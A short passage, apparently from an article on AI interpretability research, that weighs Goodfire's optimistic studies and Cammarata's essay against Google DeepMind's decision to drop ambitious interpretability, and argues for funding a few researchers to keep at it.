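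Both studies come from Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so benefits from optimism about it, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Still, the essay appeared only ten months after Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up on the larger goal. That team says it can't rule out that the ambitious approach would work with more time and investment. If the evidence keeps improving, the companies may want to return to it, and they can do so quickly only if some researchers have kept working on the problem. Someone would have to pay a few people to do that, inside the companies or elsewhere.
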